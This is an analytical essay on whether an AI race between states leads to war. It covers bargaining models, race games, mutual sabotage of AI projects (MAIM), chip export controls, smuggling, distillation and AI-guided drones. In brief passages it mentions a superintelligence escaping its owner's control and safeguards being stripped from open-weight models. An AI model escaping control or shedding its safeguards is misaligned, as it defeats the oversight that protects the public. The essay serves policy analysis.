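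But better information does not always bring peace. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that most models that attribute war to poor information imply that fully informed states would never fight. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and went to war after it had become more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. An accurate report on a rival's AI programme could likewise show a government that it had more to fear than it thought.

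### Promises that a stronger state would break

A commitment problem exists when both sides would gain from a bargain but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. An advantage in striking first can create one. In the example, if A would win with a probability of 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if B attacked first, A needs 65 to give up the chance of a surprise attack and B needs 45, which together exceed the 100 available. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split, for example, to a war in which neither surprised the other, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

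AI could increase the advantage of surprise, since a cyber attack works best before the victim knows of the flaw it exploits. But Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders believed strongly in it in 1914, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of bargains both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

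He considers preventive war, which a state begins because it expects to be weaker later, more common. Suppose a prize is worth 100 in each of ten periods, or 1,000 in all. A war now would settle who gets it in all ten, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. B has a 0.5 chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 to B.

Now suppose that A is about to acquire a technology that will cut B's chance of winning a war to 0.2 from the next period. If B waits, a war over the nine remaining periods would be worth 0.2 × 900 − 10 = 170 to it. A will know this and offer no more than 170. In the first period, A can offer B at most the whole prize, worth 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 270 to B, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so B fights.

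Both sides would do better to divide the prize equally for all ten periods, for 500 each. A can promise that today, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. As Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. B does not expect A to attack, and neither side is mistaken about anything.

Peace is possible if B's chance of winning falls only to 0.47. A war in the next period would then be worth 0.47 × 900 − 10 = 413 to B. Adding the first period's 100 brings A's best offer to 513, which is more than the 490 B would expect from fighting now. B could go on losing three percentage points every period, down to 0.23 in the tenth, and would never gain by fighting. A drop to 0.2 in one step leads to war, even though the gradual decline leaves B almost as weak.

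So the speed of a shift in power can matter more than its size. Powell finds that a large and rapid shift can make a bargain impossible in preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining, such as strategic territory. China's economy grew enormously relative to America's over four decades, and the two countries did not fight over it. The military leap that Aschenbrenner predicts would be much faster. If he is right, the prospect of that leap makes the lead attractive but also gives rivals a reason to attack. Goldstein makes a similar argument about conflict between people and AI, and suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities.

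The LessWrong post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a sudden leap makes war less likely because the leader becomes too strong to challenge. That may be true after the leap, but in Fearon's model the dangerous time is beforehand, when the rival can see the leap coming and still has a good chance of winning. The post considers this case and argues that even a stronger state would hesitate to attack a challenger if doing so risked nuclear retaliation.

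Nuclear weapons change the example, but only because the losses would be so large. Larger losses from war make fighting now less attractive to B, but they also let A offer B less later. B would prefer to give way only if its losses exceeded 400, two-fifths of everything at stake. In a full nuclear exchange, they would be far greater. B might still attack if it believed it could keep the war small.

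The record of preventive attacks suggests that such caution is real. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Since 1945, states have been far more careful with nuclear-armed rivals. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those three target countries had nuclear weapons.

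Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that an AI race would end in preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war to stop something that looks harmless, such as training a model. Fearon himself, in a 2025 essay for RAND, an American research organisation, expected countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, the shift in power will be smaller than B fears in the example.

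But Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance move against it. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A crisis there would now affect both territory and future power in AI, the kind of stake that Powell argues is hard to bargain over.

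AI could also, in theory, help with commitment problems. Rendall and colleagues mention the idea that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, for example if both sides inspected a system and then gave it the power to carry out an agreement. No government has such a system, and a state with a decisive lead could switch one off or replace it.

### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. Only one person can hold a throne, and only one country can be the first to build superintelligence. Fearon accepts that countries could fight over such a stake if the costs of war were small and they had bad luck, but he doubts that many stakes are truly indivisible, because governments can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have avoided wars by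 drawing lots for building contracts.

A lottery would work in the example too. If A and B drew lots for the whole prize, with odds of 60 to 40 in A's favour, A could expect 60 instead of the 50 it would get from war, and B 40 instead of 30. But if B lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect 30 from fighting. Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem, because there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, but the loser has no reason to honour it.

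In the case of AI, the winner might break the deal. Amodei's offer to share the benefits with countries that join a democratic coalition divides the economic part of the prize, and rivals might find it attractive. The military part is harder to divide, because a state strong enough to defeat all the others could give its rivals 40% of the gains one year and take them back the next. Rivals who kept their own means of defence could hold it to the bargain, but then no state would have a decisive strategic advantage.

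### What rational bargaining leaves out

Fearon sets aside two common causes of war: leaders can be irrational, and they can profit from wars while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He calls the second very important in practice, but he wanted to find out how war could occur without it. An AI race gives some people a private interest in rivalry. By warning of a Chinese lead, a company can gain contracts and lighter regulation, and a minister can gain a bigger budget, whether or not the warning is accurate.

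Ideology can also rule out a bargain that the model assumes is possible. A government that regards a territory as sacred, or a neighbour as subhuman, may refuse a payment that a calculating state would accept. UNESCO's founders blamed such beliefs for the Second World War. Fearon also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

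War may also start through error, such as when an officer misreads a warning or a message arrives late. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, because states in the same position sometimes fight and sometimes settle. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came down heads. We can therefore use the model to show that a fast AI race raises the danger of war, but not to forecast a war in a given year.

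### Two kinds of race

Fearon's model begins with a dispute, but states may also arm against each other when neither wants anything the other has. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. A government may build a data centre to defend its networks, but its neighbour sees something that could be used to attack. Fearon stresses that the security dilemma explains why states arm better than it explains why they fight. The outcome also depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would hold back.

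In the tables below, states A and B each choose either to race or to restrain their AI programmes. The first number in each box is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
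| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Reassurance does not help, because a state that knows its rival will hold back has even more reason to race.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may each leave to chase a hare. In this game, A's best outcome is for both sides to hold back, so it races only if it thinks B will. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Messages and inspections can change the outcome by giving each side reason to trust the other.

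The two tables differ only in whether a state would rather win the race or have no race, and that depends on what its leaders believe a win would bring. Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own AI, or to provoke a war during the race, is in a stag hunt. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders may be preparing for a race that China has not fully joined, and their preparations could draw it in.

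In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They think racing is so dangerous that each side would gladly stop if the other did. They also hold that the greater the benefit of mutual restraint, the less trust it requires. This is true in the stag-hunt table, where if mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 4, A needs to think B only 12.5% likely to hold back.

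But the worst outcome matters as much as the best. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That assumption makes a race so dangerous, but it also means that a state that held back alone could lose its independence. Suppose that holding back alone is worth −50 to A instead of 1, and that mutual restraint is still worth 10. A would then need to be about 88% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself.

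In their own numerical example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it refrains, which it considers as bad as the catastrophe. A government that cares above all about survival will therefore build one. An agreement would make restraint safer only if it reduced the American estimate of China's chance of building one to below 10%.

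Fearon thinks that a small group of states should be able to solve a true stag hunt easily by talking. If he is right, a race that continues after leaders have talked suggests that at least one of them would rather win than cooperate, or does not believe what the others say. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, if their leaders judged the dangers of winning to be high enough.

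### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tried to answer this by counting how often past arms races were followed by war. In 1979, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71 (4%). That difference is unusually large for a study of politics.

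Paul Diehl challenged the result in 1983. Wallace had counted pairs of enemies in the two world wars as separate cases, so a few enormous wars supplied much of his evidence. His index could also indicate a race when only one side was arming quickly. Diehl combined the linked cases and required both sides to be building up their forces. Among the 86 disputes that remained, war followed three of the 12 with a mutual build-up (25%) and ten of the 74 without one (14%), a smaller difference than Wallace had found.

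Susan Sample revisited the disagreement in 1997 and found that mutual build-ups did make disputes more likely to end in war, even after allowing for many of Diehl's criticisms. She later found this link among major powers before 1945 but not in the nuclear age. That fits Fearon's model, in which a very destructive war leaves more room for agreement. It also fits the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union ran history's most expensive arms race without fighting each other directly.

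All three studies started from disputes, so they could not detect an arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison corrected this in 2005 by starting from pairs of rivals between 1816 and 1993. They counted an arms race when both rivals increased their military spending or their number of soldiers by at least 8% a year for three years. Disputes and wars were more likely among rivals in an arms race. Katzke and Futerman cite this study to support their claim that arms races can cause conflict.

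It is harder to show that the races caused the wars. Governments buy weapons when they expect to fight, and a bitter quarrel over territory can lead to both the weapons and the war. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem, but the rivals who race may be the ones with the worst quarrels. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that an arms race is a warning sign than that stopping the race would prevent the war.

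They also measured things that an AI race may leave unchanged. Private companies pay for most AI development, and AI has been only a small part of American military spending, as Scharre pointed out. Two countries could compete fiercely in AI without either's military budget growing by 8%.

Samuel Huntington's 1958 distinction between races in numbers of weapons and races in quality may matter more here. He thought that races in numbers led to war more often. A race in numbers can give one side a lasting lead, and it costs so much that governments stir up public hatred of the enemy to justify the spending. In a race for quality, the next invention can put the other side ahead. In *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, the LessWrong contributor applies this distinction to AI and expects progress to be mainly in quality and therefore safer. But the most capable models also depend on huge numbers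 of chips and the power stations to run them. And if AI can speed up its own improvement, the next invention may extend the leader's advantage instead of reversing it.

### Peace through the threat of sabotage

A government might threaten to wreck a rival's AI project if neither trust nor inspection will stop the rival from leaping ahead. In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, described a system of such threats. They named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

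Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If the state controls the superintelligence, it can threaten everyone else's survival. If it loses control, the AI may do the same. Rivals would therefore interfere before the project was complete. They could spy on it, secretly sabotage the training of a model, openly attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none should think a bid for dominance worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and believe sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in it.

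In the ten-period example, MAIM would let B keep its chance of winning from dropping to 0.2. A could not promise to stay at its present strength, but B's ability to damage the project would hold A there. That would help keep the peace if B could reliably do the damage and both sides accepted it as a limited act.

Critics doubt both conditions. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a forecast about software, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that governments would struggle to tell when a rival was close to a dangerous breakthrough, or to be sure of stopping it. A model's trained parameters are a file that a developer can keep copies of. If algorithms improve enough to need fewer chips, saboteurs will also have more places to search.

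Sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme gives some idea of what to expect. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. No war followed, so sabotage can stay limited. But Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Unlike China and the United States, it also had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with.

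In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if developers make their projects very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat will be to fire missiles at them. They call that situation dangerously unstable. Rivals could then stop the state with the best-defended project only by an act of war.

A government that threatens secret sabotage also faces the problem Japan had in 1904. To deter a rival, it must convince the rival that the sabotage would work. If it reveals how it has broken into a data centre, the rival will fix the weakness, but if it keeps quiet, the rival may not believe the threat and may carry on with the project.

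Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties. They want states to tell each other in advance which steps would lead to which responses, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge of a rival's projects, and that the threat of sabotage can encourage states to agree on verification.

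Their point about imperfect knowledge is fair, because a company or ministry may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions on a data centre that a rival has a 40% chance of disabling. But the safety measures have drawbacks. Bombing a data centre in a desert is less likely to kill civilians, so an attacker can justify it more easily, and openness that reassures a rival may also help it choose its target. MAIM could delay a bid for dominance, which would help if the speed of the shift is what causes war. But it would have the two sides repeatedly and secretly attack each other's most valuable installations, and it works only if neither ever mistakes one of those attacks for the start of something larger.

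### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing by using the two assumptions behind the case for it. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They grant both for the sake of argument, then point out that a rival who shares these beliefs has strong reason to stop the leader.

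The paper considers three ways the leader could avoid an attack and finds fault with each. First, its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to hurry. Second, the leader might hide the project, but data centres, power supplies and the movements of researchers would reveal it, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Third, its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that requires a close race, which would leave nobody the spare months that advocates of a lead promise to spend on safety.

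If spies can steal the leader's model, rivals keep up and the lead disappears, but if the leader shuts the spies out, rivals may see force as their only remaining choice. An attacker might hope to keep such a strike small by using cyber weapons or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the teams that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such a game shows that players find this reasoning natural, but unlike real governments, they don't risk losing cities.

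A leader that escaped attack would still have to control the AI it had built. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can follow, and Katzke and Futerman argue that such speed leaves the least time to develop methods of control. They also expect success to concentrate power in so few hands that American democracy might not survive. In the comments on *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, imagined officials who know that running their system at higher power is dangerous, but who accept another 5% of risk each time because they believe their rivals will do the same.

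Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against those who want to race for superintelligence because it would give the winner power over everyone else. It is weaker against governments that want better AI for their armed forces and economies. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But much of the preparation for the two aims looks the same. Both require large data centres, advanced chips and the best researchers, and both give governments reasons for secrecy. A Chinese planner who reads Aschenbrenner or Amodei on military superiority will find it hard to assume that the next American data centre serves the more modest aim.

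## Can advanced AI be kept in few hands?

Whether countries race for a lead in AI or agree to limit it, the benefit depends on how long the technology stays scarce. A lead is worth the risks of a race only if rivals cannot copy the winner's systems within months. Likewise, two powers that cap their own AI gain little if a third country or an armed group can build or download something as good.

### Where the bottlenecks are

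Developers train the best models on specialised chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Three companies supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms can largely decide who gets the chips. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes how the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

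Chinese firms still cannot build the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief, though their spending on chipmaking tools rose by more than 53% in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

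The size of the largest training runs is another obstacle. They need tens of thousands of chips or more, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and the buildings, cooling plant and substations are visible in satellite images.

Developers can also keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own servers and sell only access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in 2026 the US government told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, partly because many foreigners work legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone. A government can thus quickly cut off access to a model kept on its developer's servers, but in this case Americans lost access too.

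### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but points out that they depend on abilities they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when a dealer diverts it through a third country, and stopping a barred company from renting the same computing power online.

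Renting was the easiest way around the export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

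BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its order between them. The seller must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

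The rule adds licence requirements, with some exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of both chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Chinese companies still have some lawful options. The new data centre control does not cover data centres inside the United States, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The control's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it wider powers. The House of Representatives has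 passed that bill but the Senate has not, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Yet the control's first effect went further than its text requires. Singh cites a CNBC report that chip sellers were telling cloud companies to drop their Chinese customers altogether if they wanted more chips.

While Washington was closing the rental route, it had also allowed some direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is now two generations behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

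The US government approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government then held up the deliveries. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips under Chinese import licences arrived in August 2026, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to go further, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter.

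According to Brookings, Beijing refused because Chinese regulators no longer consider American chip companies reliable partners. If so, the chips now give the United States less diplomatic leverage, because it cannot gain much by threatening to withhold something China has already decided to do without.

### What the controls have achieved

Smugglers have supplied some of the chips that China could not buy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total AI compute. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on court cases and press investigations into chips leaving legitimate suppliers, and the other on the number and size of dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It could not tell whether investigators had found a tenth of the diverted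 chips or most of them.

In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of directing a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, but they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

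Military laboratories need only a small share of the restricted chips that reach China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are plenty for training software to recognise tanks, though they would make no difference to a company with millions of customers.

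Chinese AI companies have also gained access to newer chips. When a developer starts training a model, it fills the weights with random numbers, in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes recovering these patterns from published weights. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, and the method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method shows which chips started the training but not where they were, and before November the companies might have rented them abroad. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining such servers and of using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

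The same research weakens the argument that training is too big to hide. Unemployment Labs estimates that each model needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 of these chips, so even the largest training run would have fitted into about 42 racks, which an inspector looking for city-sized data centres would miss.

US export controls have worked better against some targets than others. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that the restrictions on chipmaking tools significantly slowed China's chip industry, and that the lack of competitive hardware kept Chinese cloud companies from building much abroad. But Chinese laboratories adapted to a shortage of compute and still produced highly competitive models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply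 with the earlier rules, and put great effort into making its software efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces that adjustment to the controls.

Brookings adds that Chinese start-ups have far less capital than their American rivals, so chips do not explain the whole gap between them. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed.

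### How capability spreads without chips

Researchers publish many of the methods behind AI. Google described the transformer, the design today's language models are based on, in a public paper in 2017, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training a model to reason. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, but employees take what they know to new jobs, and a rival that knows something is possible can skip much of the searching.

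Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product and can remove its safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China also cannot recall copies held abroad.

How far open models trail the best closed ones depends on the measure. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The AI Security Institute's more recent figure of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. In August 2025 Epoch had found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within about a year. That figure matters most for a small group with little money, while a state can afford the servers that the largest open models need.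 None of these figures measures how well an army would perform with the models. The gap may also be larger than it looks, because developers can tune their models to do well on tests and companies may have better models that they have not released.

A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a small model that could follow instructions. They trained it on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. But Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such copies picked up the original's style far better than its knowledge. Developers with strong models of their own can get more from distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about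 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it still has to show its model's answers to paying customers.

A rival could also get the model itself by stealing its weights. The Cipher Brief reported that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, faced 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. He had taken documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not a trained model. Weights are still a tempting target, because a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce can fit on a few hard disks.

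Even if no one stole, copied or published anything, training a model to a given level of ability would take less compute over time. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, a developer would need 1/81 as much after four years. A run that takes 60,000 H100s today would then take about 740 for the same length of time, just below the limit in the November rule.

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of eight months for language models, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the fall was about fourfold a year.

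| Estimate | Fall in one year | Fall in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slowest | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 256 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fastest | 5.3 times | about 780 times |

A treaty or export rule based on a fixed amount of compute could therefore remain useful for many years or become obsolete in two or three. Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the compute savings appear only at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly.

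As training gets cheaper, more people can build AI at any given level of danger. The gap between rivals need not close, because the leader can use the same savings to train something better. Unilateral control can therefore survive if only the lead matters, but agreed limits cannot if they are meant to keep a particular capability out of everybody's hands.

### The AI in a drone

Much of the AI that armies already use in battle does not need a frontier model. Engineers in Ukraine and Russia have put small image-recognition programs on attack drones. A pilot flies the drone by video and picks a target. The software then locks on to the target's shape and steers the last few hundred metres, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the pilot's signal.

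In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her report draws heavily on Ukrainian officials and developers, some of whom have products to sell, but even half that improvement would save many drones and pilots. Ukrainian developers train small models on limited battlefield data and run them on cheap computers.

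Targeting and guidance systems are cheap enough for mass use. Reuters reported in 2024 that one Ukrainian developer hoped to build a simple targeting system around a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, for about $150. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each.

Russian drones use similar hardware. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for robots, on a Chinese-made board. Nvidia sells a basic kit from that family for $249. By the measure in the American rules, its processor scores about 270, less than 2% of an H100's score. American sanctions forbid selling these modules to Russia, but hobbyists and manufacturers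 around the world buy them, and a smuggler can carry dozens in a suitcase.

The V2U would count as an autonomous weapon if it works as the Ukrainians say. Wreckage can show what a drone carried, but not how much it operated without human control. Ukraine also has reason to stress the threat. Bondar found no fully autonomous systems in regular use on the Ukrainian side, where people still chose the targets.

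Armed groups already use drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and jihadists in the Sahel and criminal gangs in Mexico and Colombia have since carried out drone attacks. Most of the documented attacks relied on a human pilot, and there is much less evidence that such groups have used onboard targeting. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied to Libya's recognised government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the drones had attacked that way.

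Cost is unlikely to hold armed groups back for long. In 2016, the Chinese company DJI sold a consumer drone that could follow a moving person. A rule strict enough to keep this technology from militants would have to cover cameras, toys and farm equipment, and no government is proposing one.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of chip controls can concede most of this and still support them. They say the controls don't need to keep a capability scarce forever, because even a few months of scarcity give other people time to prepare. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that opposes the controls, observed in a May 2026 post that the debate has already moved from whether the controls can contain China to "for how long", and it treats this shift as a sign that the controls are weak (Internet Governance Project, 2026).

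The argument from delay is strong for cyber attacks. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can report them to the software's makers before an open-weight model finds them. The makers would have four to seven months, based on the AI Security Institute's figures. Engineers can write most repairs in that time, but customers also have to install them.

In March 2017 Microsoft released a free update that fixed a flaw in Windows. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May the WannaCry worm used that tool to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. The update had been available for two months, but many trusts had not installed it or were running systems too old to receive it. An extra month would have helped only those that used it to update or replace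 their systems.

Other defences take much longer. An army that wants to protect its bases from guided drones must buy interceptors and train crews, and replacing the control systems in power stations can take decades. Four months is very little time for either, so delay mainly helps a government that starts work before the delay ends.

Delay can also harm relations between rivals. The controls slow China but not the United States, which widens the gap between them and adds to the danger of preventive war that Fearon described. American officials could help the peace by using the time to negotiate limits, but if they use it only to get further ahead, they will give China more reason to fear the outcome. China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule by promising unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

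### Having it and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when a technology has uses throughout the economy, the country that gains most is the one that spreads it widest, which need not be the one that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers, put new machine tools into factories of every kind, and overtook every other country. Ding's argument challenges the assumption, common among people who count chips and models, that whoever has the technology also has the power it brings.

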